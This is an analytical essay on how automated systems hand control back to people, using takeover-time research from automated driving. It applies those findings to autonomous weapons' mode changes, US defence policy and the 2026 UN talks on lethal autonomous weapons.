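A 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton found that the time drivers take to resume control depends heavily on how much time they are given. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives the review's averages for the most common time limits.

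| Time allowed | Average time taken | Share of the time used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so average takeover times partly reflect how much time the experimenters allowed. If a designer cut the time limit to match the average, drivers would probably take over faster on average but drive worse.

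Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take back control, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. In a few studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the request included sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Age had no consistent effect.

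Most drivers in laboratory studies take over several times in one session, so a driver asked to do so after months of uneventful driving may be slower. A weapon crew could also get out of practice. Unannounced requests to take back control during exercises would help, and would show commanders how long their crews need.

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging just 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may have been professional testers who were expecting trouble. Whatever the reason, the gap between these times and the laboratory figures makes it risky to apply the laboratory figures directly to ordinary driving, let alone to weapons.

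### The slowest drivers

If a system gives drivers only the average response time to take back control, a large share of them will not have enough. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that most drivers respond fairly quickly while a minority take much longer. These slow responses determine the risk of a collision. Published averages may understate them because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the averages exclude drivers who never reacted.

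In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which is common for data with a long tail of slow times, the share of drivers not yet in control would be roughly as follows.

| Time allowed | Drivers not yet in control |
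|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the average) | 42% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1.2% |

Even with a ten-second limit, about 12 in every 1,000 drivers would not respond in time, and on the motorway their cars would begin to stop. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't establish a safe time limit, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Liang and colleagues propose a takeover time limit that adapts to the driver, set at the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. More time improves the outcome up to a point, but an unnecessarily long limit makes it worse, and a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm. A weapon system could adapt the timing of its request in the same way, but in a missile attack the enemy largely determines how much time is available.

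### Hands on the wheel before understanding

In many of these experiments, the takeover ends when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Both actions are easy to measure, but neither proves that the driver understands the traffic. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers took to get ready physically hardly changed between situations, perhaps because much of it is reflex. The time until they made a deliberate input varied more. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. They probably spent the extra second looking and deciding, since their hands had no further to move in dense traffic.

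Some drivers who take over still can't deal with the danger. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who found that regaining stable control was almost impossible in some cases and recommended that the car stop without asking the driver.

Late requests make this worse. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond what their systems could handle. The cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes. A driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have done so more than two seconds after the car crossed the line. A request this late formally makes the driver responsible without giving him a realistic chance to prevent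 the accident. Similarly, a weapon that returned control half a second before a wrongful launch would make its operator responsible for a launch he had no realistic chance to stop.

### Sharing control instead of trading it

One way to avoid a difficult handback is to keep the person working throughout. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about this approach. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns at a task, while in shared control they work on it at the same time. A car can share control through a steering wheel that pushes gently toward the path the computer has calculated, so the driver can feel what the computer is doing and push back. By the paper's definition, an aid that only warns or recommends isn't shared control.

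Abbink argues for shared control as long as drivers remain responsible when the automation fails. He cites a simulator study in which the computer's steering failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had left the steering to the computer drove off the road, while those who had been steering with it stayed on. He would accept traded control once manufacturers are ready to take responsibility for an automated car.

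De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a curve is very unlikely. In ordinary driving, the benefits of sharing control are small. In one study, drivers who shared control stayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane instead of 8.7, but drove about 8 km/h faster. He also uses a simulator study of emergency steering to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right in 99 percent of them and steered into danger in the rest. He expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control and pushes hard on the wheel, and 228 if it pushes gently.

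De Winter concedes that inattention and overreliance contributed to fatal crashes with automated driving systems, but notes that the NTSB also attributed them to other causes, including a truck driver who didn't give way and a damaged roadside crash barrier. He adds that Waymo was deploying cars without a steering wheel, which have no driver to take over, while Mercedes-Benz had announced a system that let its driver read the news under certain conditions. A company can therefore avoid handing control back to a person, but only if its car can deal with every situation it meets or stop safely.

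The three authors agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. For a ship, this would favour letting the machine handle a missile raid over empty ocean, but keeping people working on the tracks in a busy strait.

A person and a machine can't share a missile launch the way they can share steering, but they can share the work that leads up to it. In the Dutch naval prototype, both assessed every track, and an operator who has been doing that throughout an attack has much less to catch up on when the automatic fire stops. But this keeps him busy, and reducing his workload was one of the main reasons to automate.

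### Recalling an operator during an attack

A weapon operator who takes back control has to work out the situation from a display, whereas a driver can look up and see the road. The operator needs to know which tracks the system has fired at, which interceptors are still in flight, how the system has classified the remaining tracks, and why it is handing back control. If he doesn't notice that an interceptor is already on its way, he may waste another on the same missile.

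In the earlier example of a ship under missile attack, 15 seconds went to steps that no operator can speed up, and each decision took 10 seconds. The results below also include the time an operator needs to regain an understanding of the situation.

| Time to rebuild the picture | Slower missiles handled (92 s warning) | Faster missiles handled (32 s warning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| 10 s | 6 | 0 |
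| 20 s | 5 | 0 |

The delay is an assumption, since the driving experiments don't measure anything like this task. The delay matters most against fast missiles, which are also the strongest reason for using automatic fire. A system should therefore avoid returning control in the middle of a raid if it can wait for a lull. If a captain has authorised automatic fire for three minutes, the end is planned, like a motorway exit, and the system can warn the crew well before it.

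A system can also reduce its autonomy gradually. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, studied cars that kept driving while the driver went back to supervising them. A ship's system could similarly move from automatic fire to management by consent, where it would still prepare each shot but a person would decide whether to fire.

The disadvantage is that people have another mode to confuse with the others. Under UN Regulation 157, when a car's automated system turns off, the car may not switch by itself to another function that keeps it moving or steering, although emergency braking and similar protections stay on. A ship that followed this rule exactly would lose useful help, so it would need a clear announcement of what the system had stopped doing and what it was still doing.

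### If nobody answers

The minimum-risk manoeuvre works because a stationary car is usually safer than a moving one without a driver. For a weapon, the closest equivalent is to stop firing. That is a good default for a weapon used to attack, and for a ship on a quiet patrol. But when a ship is under attack, stopping may get the crew killed, and the operator may not be responding because the first missile has already hit the ship.

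| Situation | A reasonable default | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drone searching for vehicles | Stop attacking and fly home | Its side loses an opportunity or the drone |
| Ship on a quiet patrol | Hold fire | A surprise attack gets through |
| Ship under attack, sensors working | Fire only at fast, low, inbound missiles, for a limited time | The system mistakes a low-flying aircraft for a missile |
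| Ship under attack, radar unreliable | Use decoys and jamming, and hold fire on anything doubtful | A missile gets through |

The last default is the least satisfactory because holding fire may lose the ship, firing may destroy an airliner, and no setting removes both risks. The captain should choose the setting before the attack, because the choice depends on how much civilian traffic is nearby and how likely an attack is.

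The system can also stop in stages. A missile interceptor that depends on the ship for guidance may miss if the system shuts down while the interceptor is in flight. If the target is clearly a missile, the system should start no new engagements but finish guiding the interceptor. If the target's identity has become doubtful, the system should destroy the interceptor instead, where the weapon allows this.

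UN Regulation 157 also requires the car to record when the driver turned the system on or off, when and why the car signaled him to take over, and when he overrode the system, with times accurate to one second. This requirement is worth copying for weapons. A similar record might have settled some of the disagreement about who or what decided to fire at the Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

### Passing decisions to a person when the data are doubtful

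Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, proposed a related arrangement in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A weapon could take low-stakes, reversible actions by itself, such as moving or collecting more sensor data. A strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's approval. The system would also pass decisions to a person whenever trust in its inputs dropped or its proposed action didn't match its own assessment. If approval didn't arrive within a set time, the system would abort.

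He would put the permission check outside the AI system, at the point where the weapon acts, and preferably in hardware the AI doesn't control. An opponent who fooled the AI would then not automatically get past the check. The fire-inhibit switch on an Aegis ship already works in much the same way.

Passing doubtful decisions to a person is harder to get right, because the person may have no better information than the machine, as on Air France 447. A weapon operator can improve on the machine's judgement if he has another source of evidence, such as a camera, a radio call to the aircraft or a report from another ship. Without one, he is guessing too, and handing him the decision mostly changes who is responsible for it.

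Jamming can also cast doubt on many tracks at once. If it affects 20 tracks and each takes 10 seconds to judge, one operator needs 200 seconds, even if he already understands the situation. The slower missiles in the earlier example arrive in 92 seconds. An enemy who knew about the rule could jam the radar just to overload the operator. The system would cope better if it could still assess some tracks using a second sensor and sent him only the rest, starting with those that might have people on board.

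Aborting when approval is late suits Oktenli's example, a loitering munition about to hit a target near protected civilian infrastructure. The munition can circle or abort the strike, and the people nearby are safer. A ship under attack has no comparably safe option. If the captain has authorised automatic fire at missiles, one brief drop in data quality shouldn't cancel the whole authorisation. The system could hold fire on the affected track for as long as an interceptor could still reach it, check the track with another sensor in that time, and ask the operator only if he has enough time to learn something new.

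## What weapons policy and arms talks say about changes of mode

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, already has a rule somewhat like Oktenli's. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The directive binds the American armed forces, but it isn't a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

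On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon must then review it every year. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. On 16 September, Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's requirement.

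### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't specify a level or require a person to approve each shot. It also requires controls and displays to make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, to report the system's status, and to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

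If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown had no display showing what the system would do next.

The requirement about activating functions comes closest to addressing who may change the mode. It requires that the operator be able to switch a function on or off, but it doesn't prohibit the system from doing so too. A ship that switched itself to automatic fire could comply as long as its crew could also turn automatic fire on and off.

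The directive's policy section neither forbids nor mentions a system-invoked shift, but some of its clauses would make a weapon that could make one harder to approve. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, so testers would have to try to fool the trigger for the shift as well as the software that identifies targets. Engagements must also stay within limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If a weapon switched to automatic because a captain was deliberately holding fire, its shots would go against the captain's intention even if they all hit missiles.

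The definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't settle who may raise the level of autonomy either. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version, which covers a weapon that, "once activated", can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention" from an operator. The word "further" suggests that a person has already done something, but they may only have turned on the whole system that morning, in a mode that required their approval for every shot.

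### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

The 2012 directive did restrict one kind of system-invoked shift. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen. If someone jammed a drone's radio, the drone could finish attacking the truck its operator had chosen, but it couldn't start looking for another.

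The 2023 version also requires senior review of autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip this review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to find its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would need the review even if its operators rarely lost contact. A review is a weaker safeguard than a ban because the officials may approve the weapon.

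A weapon must also end an engagement or ask for more input if it can't finish within the intended time and area. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so in that case it has to stop. This rule would rarely stop the drone if the commander authorised a large area and a long time.

### The exemption for urgent defence

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review. The most important exemption here covers operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on staffed bases, or on vehicles or ships with people on board. These weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects. A crewed aircraft presumably counts as materiel, although shooting it down may kill the people inside.

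This exemption covers the weapons with the strongest case for letting the system change its own mode. If the Navy let a Phalanx switch itself to automatic, the senior officials might never consider the change. The gun would still have to pass tests, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

Whether the exemption would apply depends on what it means for an operator to supervise a weapon. Under the directive, a weapon counts as supervised if it is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A self-switching Phalanx with a working off switch could meet that definition. But if the gun switches modes because nobody has answered an alarm, the unanswered alarm is evidence that nobody is supervising it. A weapon designed to switch for that reason should go to the senior officials, even if its controls would let an operator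 step in.

The same point applies to the laser Emil Michael imagined shooting down drones while soldiers slept. It could qualify for the exemption because the drones are objects and the base has people in it, but only if someone who can stop the laser stays awake.

Two other exemptions are broader. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack isn't urgent. The other covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, even without an operator supervising them. This would include some kinds of jamming. The directive therefore allows automatic jamming more freely than automatic gunfire, which is consistent with the earlier argument for automating jamming and decoys first.

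Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories. They must also use weapons in ways that fit their design, testing and operator training. The improvised standby procedure for Patriot launchers in 2003 would have been hard to defend under this rule, even though commanders introduced it to prevent another mistake.

### A weapon left in manual mode

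The United Nations talks on many of the same weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement among 128 states on 5 September.

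An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person sets the parameters of its targets. So under the draft, an Aegis captain who writes a rule for fast, low, inbound missiles is still using an autonomous weapon.

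This description became paragraph 25 of the group's report. Before the group adopted it, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put his understanding of it on record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" governed everything that followed, including the manner of engagement. The description didn't depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so.

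On that reading, a Phalanx in manual mode is an autonomous weapon, because it could select and engage targets if someone turned a switch. A navy can't take the gun out of the category by promising to keep it in manual mode. The American directive similarly treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon for senior review.

Because the category depends on a weapon's capability, not its current mode, a state can't avoid it by describing its weapons as manual in peacetime and switching them to automatic when a war begins. For the same reason, a change of mode doesn't move a weapon into or out of the category, so any rule about the change itself has to come from elsewhere in the text.

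It is less clear how far the capability test extends. Suppose a manufacturer sells a gun with the sensors and program for an automatic mode, but the crew needs a software code to unlock it. The gun seems capable of automatic fire if the code is kept on the ship, but not if the navy would first have to install new software and test it for a year. A five-minute upgrade would fall somewhere in between.

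The chair also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" meant a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular enemy formation. A class of targets from which the system selects doesn't qualify. An operator who looked at four missiles on his screen and authorised automatic fire at those four would have chosen a specific group, while one who authorised automatic fire at anything fast and low would have chosen a class.

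A state could argue from this exception that a gun in manual mode falls outside paragraph 25, because its operator picks every target. One delegation argued during the talks that the essential question was who determined the target, not the exact moment of engagement, according to another United Nations transcript. But the chair's emphasis on capability supports the opposite reading, because a gun that can also fire at targets nobody has picked keeps that capability in manual mode.

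### Whether a mode is a mission parameter

One clause in the December draft comes much closer to regulating the change of mode. Under it, states "should" ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. The word "should" makes the clause weaker than the draft's prohibitions.

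The counterpart in the September report seems to be paragraph 36(d). On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft that used the term "material" throughout. He explained that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It isn't obvious that "material" is much clearer, but a change from asking permission before firing to firing without it would be significant, substantial and material by any ordinary standard. It is less clear whether the mode is a mission parameter at all.

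The December draft lists ways to restrict an operation, including by types of targets, duration and geographical area. One can argue that these restrictions don't cover a change of mode. Suppose a captain authorises her ship to engage inbound missiles within ten miles for the next hour. If the ship then switches to firing without her crew's approval for each shot, the targets, area and hour all stay the same.

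But the same list includes the number of engagements that a weapon "can undertake autonomously". When a ship switches from firing on approval to firing automatically, that number rises from zero to as many as its ammunition allows. On this reading, a change of mode alters one of the limits the draft expects states to set. The argument lost some textual support in 2026, when the chair's proposals for the September session dropped the reference to the number of engagements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several states asked him to put it back.

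The two readings have different consequences for each kind of shift.

| What changes the mode | If parameters cover only targets, area and duration | If parameters also cover what needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| An operator turns a switch | Consistent with the clause | Consistent, because a person intervened |
| A condition that the captain set for this mission | Consistent | Consistent if setting the condition counts as intervention |
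| A threshold that an engineer set years earlier | Consistent | Doubtful |
| A threshold that the system learned during the mission | Consistent unless the targets, area or duration also change | Inconsistent |

The broader reading better suits the clause's purpose, which is to let the people responsible for a weapon anticipate and control its effects. Whether the weapon needs approval before firing affects who may die at least as much as a small change in its patrol area does. However, the drafters may not have had modes in mind. The mention of machine learning suggests they were thinking of a weapon that learns to attack something new. States could settle the question by adding that mission parameters include which functions require a person's approval.

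Before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 36(d) didn't rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person had previously authorised. The delegate also said that references to control and human judgment didn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

This reading clearly allows a pre-authorised shift. If the captain has ordered that the Phalanx may go automatic for three minutes after a radar lock, a gun that does so is carrying out her order and hasn't modified anything. Whether the reading allows a system-invoked shift depends on what counts as authorisation. A navy's purchase of a ship shouldn't count as authorising every threshold in its software, because the clause would then restrict only systems that rewrite their own programs. A better test is whether the mission's commander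 knew about the threshold and could have changed it or turned it off.

The December draft's provisions also resemble the idea of letting a weapon lower its own autonomy but not raise it. The draft asks states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon can deactivate, neutralise or destroy itself. A weapon may therefore end its own operation without human approval, but it needs human intervention to make a significant change to its mission. This approach would be too simple for a ship under attack, because people can also be killed if the ship's defence shuts itself down.

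### Disagreements about human control

Much of the argument at the September session was about whether people must be able to intervene while a weapon is operating. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate gave the example of air defence, arguing that a person probably can't intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. This is a strong objection to requiring approval or a veto for every shot, but a weaker one to requiring that the mode be chosen by a person, who can often do that before the attack.

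Israel wanted the text to refer to "control and human judgment" instead of the older phrase, "human judgment and control", which it worried implied that a person continuously controls the weapon. In its view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Canada accepted both direct and indirect control, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. The United Kingdom emphasised controls throughout a weapon's life and warned against focusing on one person's responsibility at one moment.

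These positions leave plenty of room for pre-authorised shifts. They could also allow some system-invoked shifts, if a state counted the engineers' work as part of its control over the weapon. Bangladesh's delegate, concerned about that kind of result, wanted to keep human involvement from becoming "merely remote or procedural" and said that judgment must relate to the circumstances in which force is used. An engineer who sets a threshold for every ship in the fleet knows very little about those circumstances.

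The ICRC, which promotes the law of armed conflict, took a position between these views. It agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It insisted that every autonomous weapon required measures such as limits on targets, area and duration, though the details could vary. Canada didn't regard these measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

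Under the ICRC's standard, whether a change of mode is acceptable would probably depend on how well the user could predict it. A captain can anticipate the effects of automatic fire reasonably well if she knows that only a radar lock can start it and that it can target only low-flying missiles, for no more than three minutes. She could not if the trigger were a computer's estimate of her crew's stress. The ICRC also wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

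Human Rights Watch has long called for a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign it helped found, counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Supporters of a treaty argue that if each state decides how much control is enough, the rules will restrain only the states that already want restraint. By that argument, a navy could say that almost any threshold counts as human judgment.

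The United States has generally preferred national policies and non-binding commitments, such as the declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Its directive refers to human judgment and contains no general requirement of human control. At the September session, the United States proposed wording about the law that applies in armed conflict. Canada supported the wording, and the United Kingdom considered it consistent with the convention. One argument for the American approach is that having people control every function manually isn't always the best way to protect civilians, as the Vincennes case showed. The approach also lets a government revise its rules quickly as technology changes, but the government could weaken them just as quickly.

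Russia has been among the firmest opponents of a new treaty. It has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that states should choose their own forms of control, and it voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Critics reply that existing law was written for people who choose their targets and doesn't adequately cover machines that choose them. The experts decided by consensus, so neither Russia nor the United States blocked the September text, but they may read it differently from the states that want a treaty. Türkiye also joined the consensus while stating for the record that the text created no new obligations and shouldn't become a basis for a binding instrument.

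### Two more years of talks

In November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference took up the experts' work. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but they didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews, the experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and noted that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

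The outcome of the arms talks leaves the law on weapons that change their own mode roughly as it was. Existing humanitarian law still applies to every attack, so a commander may not use a weapon that can't distinguish an airliner from a missile well enough for the circumstances. But no treaty specifically regulates who may switch the weapon to automatic. Over the next two years, states can say whether a mode is a mission parameter and whether an old setting in the software counts as human intervention.

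### American proposals in 2026

Congress could act sooner. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a five-second minimum for a human decision, but it would exclude time-critical defence, which the Pentagon's directive similarly exempts from senior review. A ship's gun that switched itself to automatic against incoming missiles might therefore avoid both requirements.

The exclusion also creates a problem specific to self-switching weapons. If the trigger that switches the weapon to operating without approval also determines whether a situation is time-critical, a false alarm would remove both the legal protection and the approval step. Congress could avoid this by requiring a commander to declare the exclusion for a particular area and period, as a captain might arm a trigger when entering dangerous waters.

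The five seconds might also be more useful before the change of mode than before each shot. In the earlier example of the faster missiles, the operator had 17 seconds left after the fixed delays. A single five-second window before the change would use less than a third of that time, however many missiles were coming. The law would still have to specify what the ship should do if the operator didn't answer, and a captain's standing order would be a better source for that than a general statute.

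Other proposals cover more than the final decision to fire. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Defense News reports that a person supervising several systems may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

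A review of the whole sequence would cover the change of mode as well as earlier steps such as identifying the target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, suggested asking whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions are well suited to the triggers for a change of mode. Investigators can easily check a rule based on a missile's range and speed. A model that infers from many signals that the crew is overloaded would be much harder to check, and a small change in the signals might change its output.

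The broader approach could also make responsibility less clear. If human judgment may enter at any stage, a navy can say that someone exercised it, whether the engineer, the officer who wrote the rule or the captain who activated it. A requirement to name the person who authorised each condition for a change of mode would help. Investigators would also need records of when and why the weapon switched. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm, which suggests that even good records might not reach the people who could learn from them.

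A revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates actions in current systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

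That assurance doesn't settle who may change a weapon's mode, because the Pentagon could regard the change as a critical decision or as a technical step before one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people often confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that the coming update should tighten the definitions. A weapon that raises its own autonomy can move between these categories during an attack. The update could require the weapon's designers to list every condition under which it would raise its autonomy, and the commander to approve that list before each mission.
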